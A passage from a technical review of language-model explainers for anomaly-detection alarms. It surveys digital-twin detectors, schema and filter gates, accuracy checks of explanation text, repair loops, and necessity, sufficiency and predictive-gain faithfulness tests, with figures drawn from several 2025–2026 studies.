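The fullest example of a rule-based design is in *Detect First, Explain Later* (Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas, 2026). Its detector is a digital twin, a software model that runs alongside a physical system. The twin consists of rules, called constraints, about how a plant's measurements should behave. For example, flow should rise when a valve opens, and a tank's level should change in line with its inflow.

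At each time step t, every constraint i compares the plant's state with what it expects and produces a violation score sᵢ(t). The twin keeps the largest:

S(t) = max over i of sᵢ(t)

It then takes the largest value over a window of W = 30 time steps:

S_window(t) = max over τ from t − W to t of S(τ)

The detector raises an alarm when S_window(t) ≥ θ. The researchers set the threshold θ for each plant using only normal data. It was about 0.60 for HAI, a set of recordings from an industrial control system, and 0.25 for BATADAL, which represents a water distribution network. Later processing merges alarms separated by short gaps and discards very brief alarms.

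Under these equations, a severe violation lasting one time step keeps the score high for the next 30 steps. A faithful explanation would therefore name the constraint with the highest score and say when it peaked. The twin also has a memory that records how long each constraint has been violated. The language model receives this record, but the published equations do not use it in the score. An explanation that "the violation persisted" could therefore be true of the plant without being the reason for the alarm. Kampourakis and colleagues credit the memory with making detection possible, since a version without it detected no attacks, so their program may use the record in a way that the equations leave out.

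A second threshold determines when the system calls the language model. The paper describes it as no higher than the alarm threshold θ, which would let the model comment on trouble before it becomes an alarm. In practice it was set to 0.60 for both plants. On HAI this equals the alarm threshold, so there are no early comments. On BATADAL it is far above the alarm threshold, so an alarm with a score of 0.40 gets no explanation. The system also waits at least 60 time steps between calls and makes at most 20 calls per data file. Alarms can therefore reach the operator without an explanation. On BATADAL these include all the borderline alarms, for which an explanation would probably be most useful.

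When the system calls its language model, GPT-5-mini, it sends the identifiers of the violated constraints, how long the violations have lasted, which parts of the process they affect and a summary of recent behaviour. The model must cite the identifiers it relies on, and it returns an explanation, a confidence estimate and, where applicable, the attack stage. Each call takes one to two seconds. In the paper's example, the model reports a mismatch between flow and tank level, citing Constraint_04, and another involving an actuator's state, citing Constraint_07. It concludes that the violations suggest "a potential integrity attack affecting process control".

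An operator can look up both constraints and see whether the plant violated them, but the violations alone don't show that an attack caused them. A jammed valve would also break the expected relation between valve and flow, and a leaking tank would break the one between inflow and level. The guess was reasonable in this example because an attack was under way at the time. In a plant where valves jam more often than attacks occur, the same conclusion would usually be wrong.

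Kampourakis and colleagues report 4 false alarms on HAI for the twin and 328 for Isolation Forest, a common learned detector that scores an input by how easily random cuts separate it from other data. The 328 appears to be a total, but the 4 is an average over five files, which had 20 false alarms altogether. The difference is still large, but the twin also missed many more attacks.

| Dataset and detector | False alarms | Share of attacks detected |
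|---|---|---|
| HAI, digital twin | 20 in five files | 57% |
| HAI, Isolation Forest | 328 | 98% |
| BATADAL, digital twin | 21 | 60% |
| BATADAL, Isolation Forest | 127 | 100% |

None of these figures measures the explanations. The language model runs after the detector has produced its result, and adding it changed the detection results only in the third decimal place. The results section gives one example explanation and a general judgement that the explanations "remained generally aligned" with the evidence and were worded less confidently when the evidence was weak. It gives no scoring scheme or count of wrong citations.

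The researchers acknowledge that this evaluation is qualitative and explain that no dataset labels the stages of an attack. Without such labels, they cannot test whether the model names the right stage. They could still have counted how often a cited constraint was violated, because the twin's records show this. They leave automatic checks of this kind to future work.

The main drawback of the design is that engineers must write the constraints. Kampourakis and colleagues expect them to take many from plant drawings, control logic and existing alarm limits, and to reuse them for similar pumps and tanks. The constraints may not transfer well to a different plant. With constraints made for HAI, only about 13% of the time windows that the detector flagged on BATADAL belonged to an attack.

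### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual gives the explainer a changed input on which the detector would decide differently. For the cooling pump, the evidence might be that lowering vibration by a quarter, with the other readings unchanged, reduces the score from 0.93 to 0.78, below the threshold of 0.80. Anyone with access to the detector can check this by running it once on the changed readings. Finding the counterfactual takes longer because a program has to search through many changes for a small one that clears the alarm. For a camera system, the changed input can be an image, as in work by Sara Pohland and Claire Tomlin.

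Readers may mistake a counterfactual for a diagnosis or an instruction. If a pump's alarm would clear at lower vibration, an operator could clear it by cushioning the sensor, but the impeller would keep wearing. Several different changes may clear the same alarm. If either less vibration or more flow would clear it, the explainer should not present one of them as the only reason. Some counterfactuals describe states the machine can never reach. These still show how the detector works, but an operator can do little with them.

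### Detectors that label their own alarms

Some detectors can give a reason for an alarm without a language model. A rule-based monitor does so when it reports the violated rule. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method for an autoencoder that monitors four reaction wheels, which spin to control the direction a satellite points. The method reads the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally) at the layer that holds the compressed input.

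The method first reduces these activations to 50 numbers, keeping the directions in which the layer's weights have most effect. It then calculates the probability dⱼ that the result belongs to each of 50 clusters found in earlier data. Finally, it uses examples with known labels. If a share Uᵢⱼ of the examples in cluster j had label i, the new alarm gets that label with probability

pᵢ = Σⱼ Uᵢⱼ dⱼ

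The labels name five shapes of disturbance: noise, a constant offset, a spike, a step and a change in frequency content. The researchers made the examples by corrupting normal recordings. The calculation needs little extra computing power, which matters on a satellite, and it cannot produce a label outside the list.

It also cannot report "none of these". The cluster probabilities add up to 1, and so do the label shares within each cluster, so the five label probabilities also add up to 1. A fault unlike any of the examples is still reported as a mixture of the five labels.

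The labels separated most shapes well when a disturbance affected all 16 measurements, but less clearly when it affected one wheel. The researchers also used wheel numbers as labels to identify the disturbed wheel. This worked well for noise and spikes, but for the other three shapes the method had a strong tendency to pick the first wheel. Capelli and colleagues interpret this as a bias in the autoencoder and present finding it as a benefit of the method. In flight, this bias could lead controllers to suspect a healthy wheel.

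The paper shows one real anomaly, for which the labels suggested an offset or a step, which matched the measurements. Even a correct label describes only the shape of the event, not what failed. It may not explain the alarm either, because the alarm depends on how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the input, while the label comes from a layer in the middle of the network.

### A language model as the detector

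Xu and Ding describe SigLLM, which finds anomalies in time series either by asking a language model which readings are anomalous or by having the model forecast the readings and flagging large differences from the measurements. The forecasting method allows a statement such as "Flow was 15% below the forecast" to be checked, although nobody may know why the model forecast that value. Direct questioning gives only the model's answer, and any explanation the model adds may not describe how it reached that answer.

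*AnomalyExplainer Explainable AI for LLM-based anomaly detection using BERTViz and Captum* (2025) describes a chatbot that explains anomalies in computer logs. It shows which words influenced the detecting model, alongside the causes and actions it suggests. Showing these together doesn't by itself establish that the suggested causes follow from the highlighted words.

A language model used as the detector must also run on every input. GPT-5-mini took one to two seconds per call in the digital-twin study, which is too slow for a monitor that makes a decision every second.

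### Gates, schemas and filters

A gate, such as the second threshold in *Detect First, Explain Later*, limits when the language model runs. An earlier paper, *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs for Interpretable Cyber-Physical Anomaly Detection* (Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas, April 2026), uses a stricter gate and also restricts what the model can write. Four hand-written heuristics check 30-second windows of SWaT data for signs of a falsified level reading, a forced valve, frozen sensors or a slowly drifting sensor. The system calls the language model only if none of them matches.

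The model must reply in a fixed schema with named fields for the type of attack, a ranked list of possible attack paths, countermeasures and a confidence score. A validator rejects replies that do not fit the schema. A plausibility filter then removes replies whose claims are physically impossible given the state of the pumps and valves. The system combines the remaining verdicts with those of the heuristics and smooths the result by majority vote over neighbouring windows.

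In a run of 1,400 time steps with four attacks, the system detected all four and raised no false alarms, while Isolation Forest flagged 273 normal windows. The researchers counted false alarms by comparing the times of the alarms with the times of the attacks, without reading the explanations, so the count measures detection and not the quality of the explanations.

The result also doesn't show how good the language model's verdicts are. The four heuristics correspond to the four attacks in the test, and the researchers had tuned them to this plant. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini produced identical detection results, which Kampourakis and colleagues attribute to the heuristics and smoothing overriding any differences between the models.

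The April paper also reports that no invented tactics or impossible attack paths remained after filtering. Any working filter would produce this result, however many bad replies it had to remove. The number of replies removed would be more informative, because a model that often proposes physically impossible causes probably also proposes many that are possible but wrong, and the filter does not catch those.

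The explanation "The vibration sensor has come loose" fits any sensible schema and is physically possible. A filter that checks only the vibration data would accept it for the cavitating pump. To reject it, the filter needs a rule that a loose vibration sensor cannot reduce the flow. Such filters can reject only explanations that break a rule engineers thought to include.

A schema is more useful if it separates different kinds of claim. For the pump, one field could give the reason for the alarm, using only items in the detector evidence. Another could list possible causes and whether each came from a manual, a past repair or the model's general knowledge. The schema should also have fields for conflicting evidence and for the check that would resolve the uncertainty. It must allow the answer "Cannot tell from this evidence", because otherwise the model cannot complete the form correctly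 when the evidence is insufficient. A confidence field should be used with caution, since the number means little until someone has compared it with how often the model was right.

### Falling back on fixed sentences

A gate or filter leaves some alarms without an explanation, and neither of the digital-twin papers specifies what the operator should see in those cases. An operator might take a blank space to mean the alarm is minor. A fixed template avoids this: "Pump A: score 0.93, threshold 0.80. Largest contributions: vibration (up 60%), flow (down 15%). Cause not determined." A short program fills in the values, and engineers can test every version of the message before the system goes into service.

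*NLLog* (2026) uses a similarly fixed record for alerts from computer logs. The record lists up to 15 sentences describing log events, each with its contribution to the score, an arrow showing the direction, and a count of how often the event occurred. In an experiment by Feustel and colleagues, experts rated text from fixed templates far above a language model's text for factual correctness.

The system could show the template immediately for every alarm and add the language model's text only after it passes the checks. The operator would not have to wait 16 seconds for the basic facts, and the numbers would be on the screen beside any explanation of them. If the model failed to respond, or the validator rejected its reply, the operator would still have the template.

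A template repeats any wrong attribution it is given, so it still depends on good detector evidence. It also cannot connect an alarm with yesterday's maintenance note unless a designer foresaw that case. Still, templates may be all the operators need in a plant with a few dozen well-understood alarms. A language model would add little there and could introduce errors of its own.

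## Checking the text against the evidence it was given

Unlike a fixed template, which can only repeat the values a program puts into it, a language model writing freely can change a number, reverse a direction or add a cause that is not in the detector evidence. Its text therefore has to be checked against that evidence. A system can do this for every alarm before an operator reads the text, but text that passes may still repeat evidence that misdescribes the detector.

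### From sentences to scores

Suppose the detector evidence for the cooling pump has three rows, and the explainer writes: "The main reason for the alarm was a 50% fall in flow. A 60% rise in vibration also contributed, as did the outlet temperature. The bearing is probably worn."

The checker first splits the text into claims that can be right or wrong on their own. The text's first sentence contains three: flow fell by 50%, the fall raised the anomaly score, and it raised the score more than anything else. The checker then finds the row of evidence each claim refers to and compares the two. It scores value, sign and rank separately, because a sentence can get one right and another wrong.

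| Item in the text | Detector evidence | Value | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow: down 50%, main reason | Down 15%, contribution +0.12, second | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Vibration: up 60%, also contributed | Up 60%, contribution +0.31, first | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Outlet temperature: also contributed | Normal, contribution −0.02, third | Not stated | Wrong | Right |
| Worn bearing | None | No source | No source | No source |

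*Value accuracy* is the share of stated values that match the evidence, here one of two. *Sign accuracy* is the share of features whose stated effect on the score has the right direction, here two of three. *Rank accuracy* is the share of features given the right importance rank, here one of three because flow and vibration are swapped, which counts as two errors.

Researchers treat missing values differently. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, leave them out. If a text covers n features and gives no value for u of them, then

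accuracy = correct / (n − u)

He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, count a missing value as correct:

accuracy = (correct + u) / n

The pump text scores 50% on the first formula and 67% on the second. A text with no numbers would score 100% on the second, so value accuracy means little unless researchers also report how often the texts state a value.

In an explanation of an alarm, each feature has two directions, whether its reading rose or fell and whether that change raised or lowered the anomaly score. For example, a drop in the flow reading can raise the score. A checker with a single "sign" field may confuse the two directions, so it should record them separately. Engineers also have to decide in advance how much rounding to allow, such as whether "nearly doubled" is acceptable for a rise of 85%.

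Two further counts cover what the three accuracies miss. The first is *omissions*, which are important features that the text does not mention. The accuracies apply only to features in the text, so "Vibration rose by 60%" would score perfectly even though it leaves out the falling flow that rules out a loose sensor. The designer has to define "important" beforehand, for instance as the top three features or enough features to cover 90% of the total contribution.

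The other count is of statements that nothing in the evidence supports, such as the claim that the bearing is worn, which may still be true.

### A credit decision with its reasons reversed

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) applies checks of this kind to a system that predicts whether borrowers will default. The system combines SHAP and LIME attributions and passes the four largest to phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. The prompt gives each attribution's direction in words and numbers.

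In the audited case, a 34-year-old applicant with an income of $92,000 asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The system predicted a 94% chance of default. The language model attributed the high risk to age, income, home ownership and the purpose of the loan.

| Feature | Contribution to predicted risk | Effect according to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.3297 | Not mentioned |
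| Home ownership (renting) | Positive | Raises risk |
| Venture loan | −0.0720 | Raises risk |
| Income | −0.0569 | Raises risk |
| Age | −0.0092 | Raises risk |

Three of the four claims have the wrong sign, and the text omits the largest contribution, a loan as big as the applicant's annual income. Two of the wrong claims reverse signs given in the prompt. The third, about age, has no source in the prompt, which gave the applicant's age but did not list it among the four drivers or give its contribution.

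The prompt also made unsupported statements more likely. It included a question about how the case compared with "typical patterns", but the only information it gave for that comparison was a list of generally important features. The model answered that the applicant resembled other high-risk cases in income and home ownership.

Pratama and Tseng propose three checks: the text must mention only features that were supplied, give each one its supplied direction, and include the largest driver. The phi-2 text fails all three. They note that one case cannot give an error rate, and phi-2 is small and old by current standards. Still, the case shows that a model can be given the correct sign and write the wrong one, even when it always picks its most probable next word and so adds no randomness.

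### Error rates in larger studies

Van den Bulck and colleagues provide better estimates of how often this happens. They took 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets, covering credit, promotion at work, school performance and law-school admission. Five language models explained every decision using its three largest SHAP values.

| Model | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy |
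|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

All five models copied numbers quite well, and the two small ones had much more trouble with directions. A checker that looked only for wrong numbers would therefore have missed most of the small models' errors. The models rarely left out any of the top three features, mentioning between 94% and almost 100% of them. It probably helped that the prompt listed exactly three and told the model to explain them.

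These rates are per feature, but an operator reads whole texts. With three features in each text, a sign accuracy of 98.6% means that roughly 4 texts in 100 contain a reversed direction. GPT-4o mini averaged nearly one reversal per text.

He and Martens found the same difference between accuracy per feature and accuracy per text. They used DeepSeek-V3 to write 100 explanations of predictions about exam results, credit, diabetes, strokes and football awards, with four features in each. Average accuracy was 99.0% for values, 95.8% for signs and 90.0% for ranks, yet 31 of the 100 texts contained at least one error. The researchers generated four sets of texts and kept the worst as a starting point for repairs, so 31% is higher than the typical rate for this model's first drafts.

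None of these studies covers anomaly alarms. In each, models explained predictions about people, using credit, education, health or similar data. Papers on alarm explainers tend to give sample explanations instead of error counts, as Kampourakis and colleagues do for their digital twin. Error rates for alarms could be higher or lower, but there are reasons to expect some of the same errors.

### Where the errors come from

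Van den Bulck and colleagues read the texts behind the differences they found between social groups and identified two sources of error. The first is that the language model's prior expectations override the evidence. In the promotion data, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as counting against the employee in 37 of 39 cases, on the reasoning that more experience goes with stability and commitment. A similar error appears in work by He and Martens, where SHAP values indicated that a lack of family support had raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the language model described it as a disadvantage.

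In the second, nothing in the evidence seems to support the decision, so the language model invents a reason. For a third of the students predicted to fail, all three top features pointed towards passing. Two of the models then described favourable features as risks, writing that students who had never failed a class had "faced challenges in the past". In the promotion data, GPT-4o mini sometimes also changed the facts. It wrote that employees with outside job offers had few, and suggested that this showed a lack of confidence in their current role.

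In 86% of the sign errors, the explanation presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. This pattern may explain the credit case better than Pratama and Tseng's suggestion that phi-2 relied on general assumptions about credit, such as that venture loans are speculative and high incomes are good. Those assumptions could account for the venture loan, but they would have led phi-2 to the correct sign for income. The model seems instead to have treated every feature it mentioned as a reason for the high risk.

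Both kinds of error can occur when a language model explains an anomaly alarm. A typical detector responds to rarity, so an unusually low reading can raise the score as much as an unusually high one. If a coupling breaks and the pump stops turning while its motor runs on, vibration may fall and set off the alarm. A language model is likely to associate low vibration with a healthy pump, so it could report a rise in vibration or attribute the alarm to another sensor. A fixed expectation also causes errors when the direction of an effect varies from case to case. In the credit system, the most common sign for income applied to only 53% of applicants, so a model that always assumed that sign would be wrong about nearly half of them.

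A language model may invent a reason whenever the evidence does not explain the alarm. A detector may add up small deviations in 50 sensors, or its threshold may be so low that ordinary variation crosses it. In either case, the model is still prompted to explain why the input is anomalous. Van den Bulck and colleagues flagged any of the students whose predicted risk of failure was above 10%. This low threshold probably helps to explain why so many flagged students had no obvious reason to be flagged.

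Background information in the prompt can also lead to unsupported claims. In the school data, the prompt included each student's health but stated that the prediction had not used it. When the health label was bad, GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 44% of its texts, compared with 2% for the same profiles with a better label. Nearly half of the mentions claimed that health affected the outcome. A maintenance note in an alarm prompt could have the same effect. The checker should accept the note as a source for "The bearing was replaced yesterday", but not for "The alarm went off because the bearing was replaced".

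An audit of alarm explanations should therefore include many difficult cases. Van den Bulck and colleagues recommend testing with counterintuitive values and with unfavourable decisions that no listed feature supports. For the pump, these would include alarms caused by unusually low readings, alarms spread over many sensors and false alarms. Almost any explainer would score well on a test set of obvious faults in which every reading moves in the expected direction.

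### Repairing a text until it passes

When a check finds an error, the system can send the text back to the language model for correction. He and Martens built several versions of this loop. In each version, one language-model call extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the text, code compares these with the SHAP table, and another call rewrites the text. Some versions give the rewriting model only the feature and the type of error, while others also give the correct answer. Another version adds a coherence adviser, which suggests ways to make the text read more smoothly.

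The table gives the number of texts, out of 100, in which the checker still reported an error after two revisions. Each language model did both the reading and the writing, so the numbers depend on both skills.

| Model | Told the kind of error | Also told the correction | Correction plus coherence adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 8 | 25 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 5 | 41 |
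| GPT-5 | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 12 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14 | 7 | 24 |

The loop clearly fixed many errors. Three models did better with the correction, while Claude and GPT-5 did slightly better without it, perhaps because they could look up the right answer in the SHAP table. The coherence adviser undid much of the improvement. It sometimes suggested grouping similar features, which changed their apparent ranks, or reversing the stated direction of an effect to agree with common sense. A system that edits its explanations for style should therefore run the check after the last edit.

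When He and Martens allowed up to ten rounds of revision, most models improved little after the first two. Some texts stopped improving because the feedback didn't address the real problem. One text listed the features in the right order but introduced the least important one with "most critically". The checker correctly reported a ranking error, but the automatic advice was to reorder the sentences. They were already in order, so the writer changed nothing.

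These counts may also omit some errors. He and Martens looked into cases where the checker had reported an error in a faithful text, but not into errors it had missed. They considered it impractical to read so many texts by hand, and an earlier validation of a similar checker had found no missed errors. The final figure of 3 is therefore the number of texts that failed the check, and the number that were wrong may differ.

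Repairs remove the errors that the check can detect, and may leave all the others. Suppose each draft has a probability p of containing an error, the checker misses a share m of the faulty drafts, and correct drafts always pass. If the system keeps producing independent drafts until one passes, the share of accepted texts that are wrong is

p × m / (1 − p + p × m)

If 30% of drafts are wrong (p = 0.3) and the checker misses 10% of those (m = 0.1), about 4% of accepted texts are wrong. If the checker cannot detect a certain kind of error at all, then m = 1 for that kind, and the share stays at 30% however many drafts the checker rejects for other reasons. Real revisions are not independent, and a writer with good feedback should do better on errors the checker can detect, but that feedback does not prompt it to correct the others.

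In *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, Pan, Meng and Suk (2026) estimated how much each student's chance of going to a four-year college would change with advanced mathematics courses. A large language model then explained each estimate from a ledger that lists a baseline, the main contributions and a residual for everything else. For one student, the baseline is 0.2289, the five listed contributions add up to −0.0340 and the residual is 0.0201, which gives an estimate of 0.2150. A large residual would show that the listed features do not account for the estimate. The language model could interpret the contributions only with phrases that the researchers had generated from the fitted model, which left it little room to invent mechanisms.

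Each text then went through an audit with four layers:

1. The ledger must add up, every cited feature must appear in the text with its value and signed contribution, and every number in the text must come from the ledger.
2. The cited features must be the influential ones.
3. The recommendation must match the one implied by the estimate or, in simulations, by the known truth.
4. The text must not recommend the course to students it would harm.

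The system repaired texts until they passed, and used about 7,300 of them to train a small model that writes the estimate, ledger and explanation itself. Every training text passed "by construction", as the researchers acknowledge, so that result doesn't measure how many errors the audit missed. The small model's own texts are a more informative test because they were not repaired. Of its texts for 1,834 students, 98.8% passed the grounding audit, which compares the text with the ledger. Most of the failures were small errors, such as a direction word that did not match a minor contribution.

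The results for the later layers were less favourable. Based on the original estimates, 34 of the 1,834 students should not have been recommended the course, but the small model recommended it to all 34. It still agreed with the original recommendations 98.1% of the time, because nearly all students were meant to take the course. An alarm explainer could likewise do well on average and fail on every instance of a rare fault.

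Simulations by Pan and colleagues, in which the relevant features were known, are the clearest evidence of what a check of the text can miss. When the training texts came from a realistic, noisy estimator, 99.8% of the small model's texts passed the grounding audit, but on average about 26% of the features they cited were irrelevant. With perfect estimates, the model cited no irrelevant features, so the errors came from the evidence, which the texts reported accurately.

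Along with an alarm explainer's pass rate after repairs, engineers should record how many first drafts failed, how many attempts the system allowed, and how many errors a person or a second checker found in the accepted texts. The second checker must take no part in the repairs, or it will miss the same errors as the first.

### Code or another language model

Code is the right tool for comparing two numbers. Pratama and Tseng argue that their checks need no language model and take microseconds, which is true once the claims are in a form that code can read. But a person or a program must first interpret "due to their age, income, and home ownership" as a claim that all three raised the risk.

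Both larger studies used language models for this reading step and code for the comparison. Van den Bulck and colleagues chose a Grok model as the reader because its developer had made none of the models that wrote the texts, and language models tend to favour text from their own family. The reader did not see the correct answers, so it could not use the evidence to fill gaps in the text. The researchers checked 100 of its extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. A 6% error rate is acceptable for comparing models that differ by 20 percentage points. It is less acceptable for deciding which texts to release from an explainer that makes errors in only 4% of them, because many of the reported errors could be the checker's own mistakes.

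Vague wording causes many of the reader's mistakes. If a text calls one contribution "slight" and another "minor", even a careful person cannot tell which was larger. In a study by He and Martens, five language models read each text and took a majority vote, which usually helped. But in 13 of 18 cases where the vote was still wrong, DeepSeek-V3.2 had been right and was outvoted, so a group that includes weaker readers can do worse than one good reader. Clearer writing is a simpler remedy. The reader made fewer mistakes when the writer used phrases such as "the second most impactful factor", and an alarm prompt could require such phrases.

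A designer might instead let a language model judge the whole explanation. *TSQueryBench* (Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 artificial time series containing patterns such as spikes, drops and changes in variability. Each series came with a correct explanation, a partly correct one with altered numbers, and a wrong one. Six language models wrote their own explanations, picked the best of the three prepared ones, and labelled individual explanations as correct, partly correct or wrong.

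| Model | Own explanation correct | Picked the best of three | Labelled a single explanation correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 38% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36% | 67% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30% | 74% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13% | 56% | 47% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 31% | 41% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 49% | 29% |

Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that language models judge explanations more reliably than they write them. Part of that difference comes from the tasks, because random guessing is right one time in three when choosing or labelling explanations but almost never produces a correct one. Labelling a single explanation is closest to what an alarm checker does, and on that task two of the six models did about as well as chance and the best was wrong 28% of the time. Several of the models are small or old, and stronger ones may do much better, but this experiment does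 not support using a language model as the only judge.

The judges' task in TSQueryBench was also harder than an alarm checker's needs to be, because they had to find the patterns in up to 500 raw readings before they could assess the explanation. If a checker has a short table of detector evidence, it only has to extract the claims from the text, and code can compare them with the table. If different readers extract different claims from the same text, the system should reject the text even if one reader finds no error, because operators may also disagree about what it means.

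## Checking the explanation against the detector's behaviour

An explanation that reports its evidence accurately still gives the wrong reason for an alarm if that evidence misdescribes the detector. To test the explanation, engineers have to change the input, rerun the detector and see whether its output changes as the explanation implies.

A small invented detector for a compressor shows how this works. It monitors temperature, vibration and pressure, and converts each reading into a deviation: the number of standard deviations between the reading and its normal average. The score is the sum of the squared deviations T, V and P:

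s = T² + V² + P²

The detector raises an alarm at 11.34. If the deviations are independent and normally distributed, about 1 normal reading in 100 exceeds this threshold.

Temperature is normally 60 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and has risen to 64 °C, 4.0 standard deviations above normal. Vibration is normally 2.0 mm/s with a standard deviation of 0.8 mm/s, and has risen to 3.2 mm/s, 1.5 standard deviations above normal. Pressure is 0.5 standard deviations from normal. The score is the sum of the squared deviations, 16 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 18.5, so the detector raises an alarm.

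Suppose the program that prepares the detector evidence ranks sensors by percentage change. Vibration has risen by 60% and temperature by 7%, so vibration comes first, and the explainer writes "High vibration set off the alarm." The explanation matches the evidence the explainer received, but temperature contributed 16 of the 18.5 points.

### Resetting sensors and keeping them

The *necessity test* resets the cited features to normal values and checks whether the alarm goes away. The *sufficiency test* keeps the cited features, resets everything else and checks whether the alarm remains. Write C for the set of cited features, x₋C for the input with those features reset, x_C for the input with all the others reset, and τ for the threshold. Then

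necessity passes if s(x₋C) < τ

sufficiency passes if s(x_C) ≥ τ

| Sensor | Deviation | Score after resetting it | Score after keeping only it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 4.0 | 2.50, no alarm | 16.00, alarm |
| Vibration | 1.5 | 16.25, alarm | 2.25, no alarm |
| Pressure | 0.5 | 18.25, alarm | 0.25, no alarm |

The explanation that blames vibration fails both tests, and one that blamed temperature would pass both.

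Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, add a tolerance ε for changes in the score. An explanation passes the sufficiency test if the decision stays the same and s(x_C) ≥ s(x) − ε. It passes the necessity test if the decision changes or if s(x) − s(x₋C) ≥ ε. They apply the tests to a language model that explains its own decisions, but the rules work for any detector that outputs a score.

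A larger ε makes the sufficiency test easier to pass and the necessity test harder. Resetting vibration lowers the score by 2.25, so the vibration explanation would pass the necessity test with ε = 2 but fail it with ε = 3. A single pass rate means very little without a stated tolerance, so Kong and colleagues treat changed decisions as the main result and report pass rates over a range of tolerances.

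An explanation can also pass by citing every sensor, because resetting all three always clears the alarm and keeping all three always preserves it. A fair test compares the cited features with the same number of features chosen at random. *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) does this for predictions about clinical trials. It divides the change in the prediction after deleting the cited passages by the change after deleting the same number of random ones. A ratio of 1 means the citations are no better than chance. For the compressor, resetting one random sensor lowers the score by 6.17 on average, so the ratio is 2.6 for temperature and 0.4 for vibration.

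A random control may be too easy to beat. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports that, in one language model, editing internal activations along a direction fitted to a cue in the prompt had a clearly larger effect than editing along a random direction. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. A similarly strict control for alarms would be to reset the sensors that the same attribution method selects for a different alarm. If this lowers the score nearly as much, the method may just be picking sensors that usually matter.

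### Alarms close to the threshold

Now suppose the temperature deviation is 3.0 instead of 4.0, with the other readings unchanged. The score is 11.5, barely enough for an alarm.

| Sensor | Score after resetting it | Fall in score | Score after keeping only it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 2.50, no alarm | 9.00 | 9.00, no alarm |
| Vibration | 9.25, no alarm | 2.25 | 2.25, no alarm |
| Pressure | 11.25, no alarm | 0.25 | 0.25, no alarm |

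Resetting any sensor clears the alarm, even pressure, which is well within its normal range. Almost any explanation of this alarm would therefore pass the necessity test. The sufficiency test is too strict, because no sensor triggers the alarm by itself and even temperature and vibration together score only 11.25, which is too low to trigger it.

The necessity test can reject good explanations when the score is far above the threshold. If temperature and vibration both deviate by 4.0, the score is 32.25, and resetting either one leaves 16.25, which is still above the threshold. Neither therefore counts as necessary, although either alone would have set off the alarm.

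Engineers should therefore report the change in score beside the change in decision. For the borderline alarm, the falls of 9.00, 2.25 and 0.25 still show that temperature contributed most. Engineers should also group test results by how far each alarm was above the threshold, because a detector with many borderline alarms will produce a high pass rate for necessity whatever the explainer writes. For this alarm, "The score was only just over the threshold, mostly because of temperature" would serve an operator better than an explanation that only names a sensor.

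### Counterfactuals and predictions

Most explanations imply a counterfactual. "High vibration set off the alarm" implies that lower vibration would have prevented it. But no vibration reading could have prevented the original alarm, because temperature and pressure alone score 16.25, which is above the threshold of 11.34. The temperature explanation's counterfactual holds, because the alarm clears once T² falls below 11.34 − 2.50 = 8.84, which corresponds to a temperature just under 63 °C.

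Although the reading was high, "High temperature set off the alarm" could still lead a reader to conclude wrongly that low temperatures are safe. The detector squares the deviations, so a low temperature of 56 °C would have produced the same score. Asking the reader to predict what the detector does at 56 °C would expose this misunderstanding, but resetting the temperature to normal would not.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this idea into a measure. A predictor, which can be a person or another model, sees an input, the decision on it and a nearby input. It predicts the decision on the nearby input, once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is its accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, the normalised gain is

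G = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 60% to 80% removes half of the errors, for a gain of 0.5. One that lowers accuracy from 60% to 50% has a gain of −0.25. Mayne and colleagues developed the measure for language models that explain their own answers, but it doesn't require the explainer and the decision-maker to be the same model.

Mayne and colleagues take nearby inputs from real records that differ from the original in at most two features. They argue that invented edits can be incoherent, and that distant inputs test what the predictor knows about the world instead of what it learned from the explanation. They also include inputs with different outcomes, which is essential for alarms. If 99% of the nearby inputs raise no alarm, a predictor that always answers "no alarm" is 99% accurate, and an explanation can improve on that by at most one percentage point.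 Mayne and colleagues separately count explanations that lead every predictor to the wrong answer, and an alarm evaluation should do the same.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) ran a prediction test on a separate model that forecast a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations from SHAP values and also served as the readers. The researchers changed the three most influential inputs and asked them whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same. The readers were right 53.3% of the time with the SHAP values and 57.9% when they also had the written explanations. This is a gain of about 0.10 by Mayne and colleagues' formula and could easily be due to chance. Answering "rise" every time would have scored 47%.

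The readers had the SHAP values in both conditions, so this result suggests only that the text added little for readers who could use the numbers. It does not show how much the text would help an operator who never sees those values.

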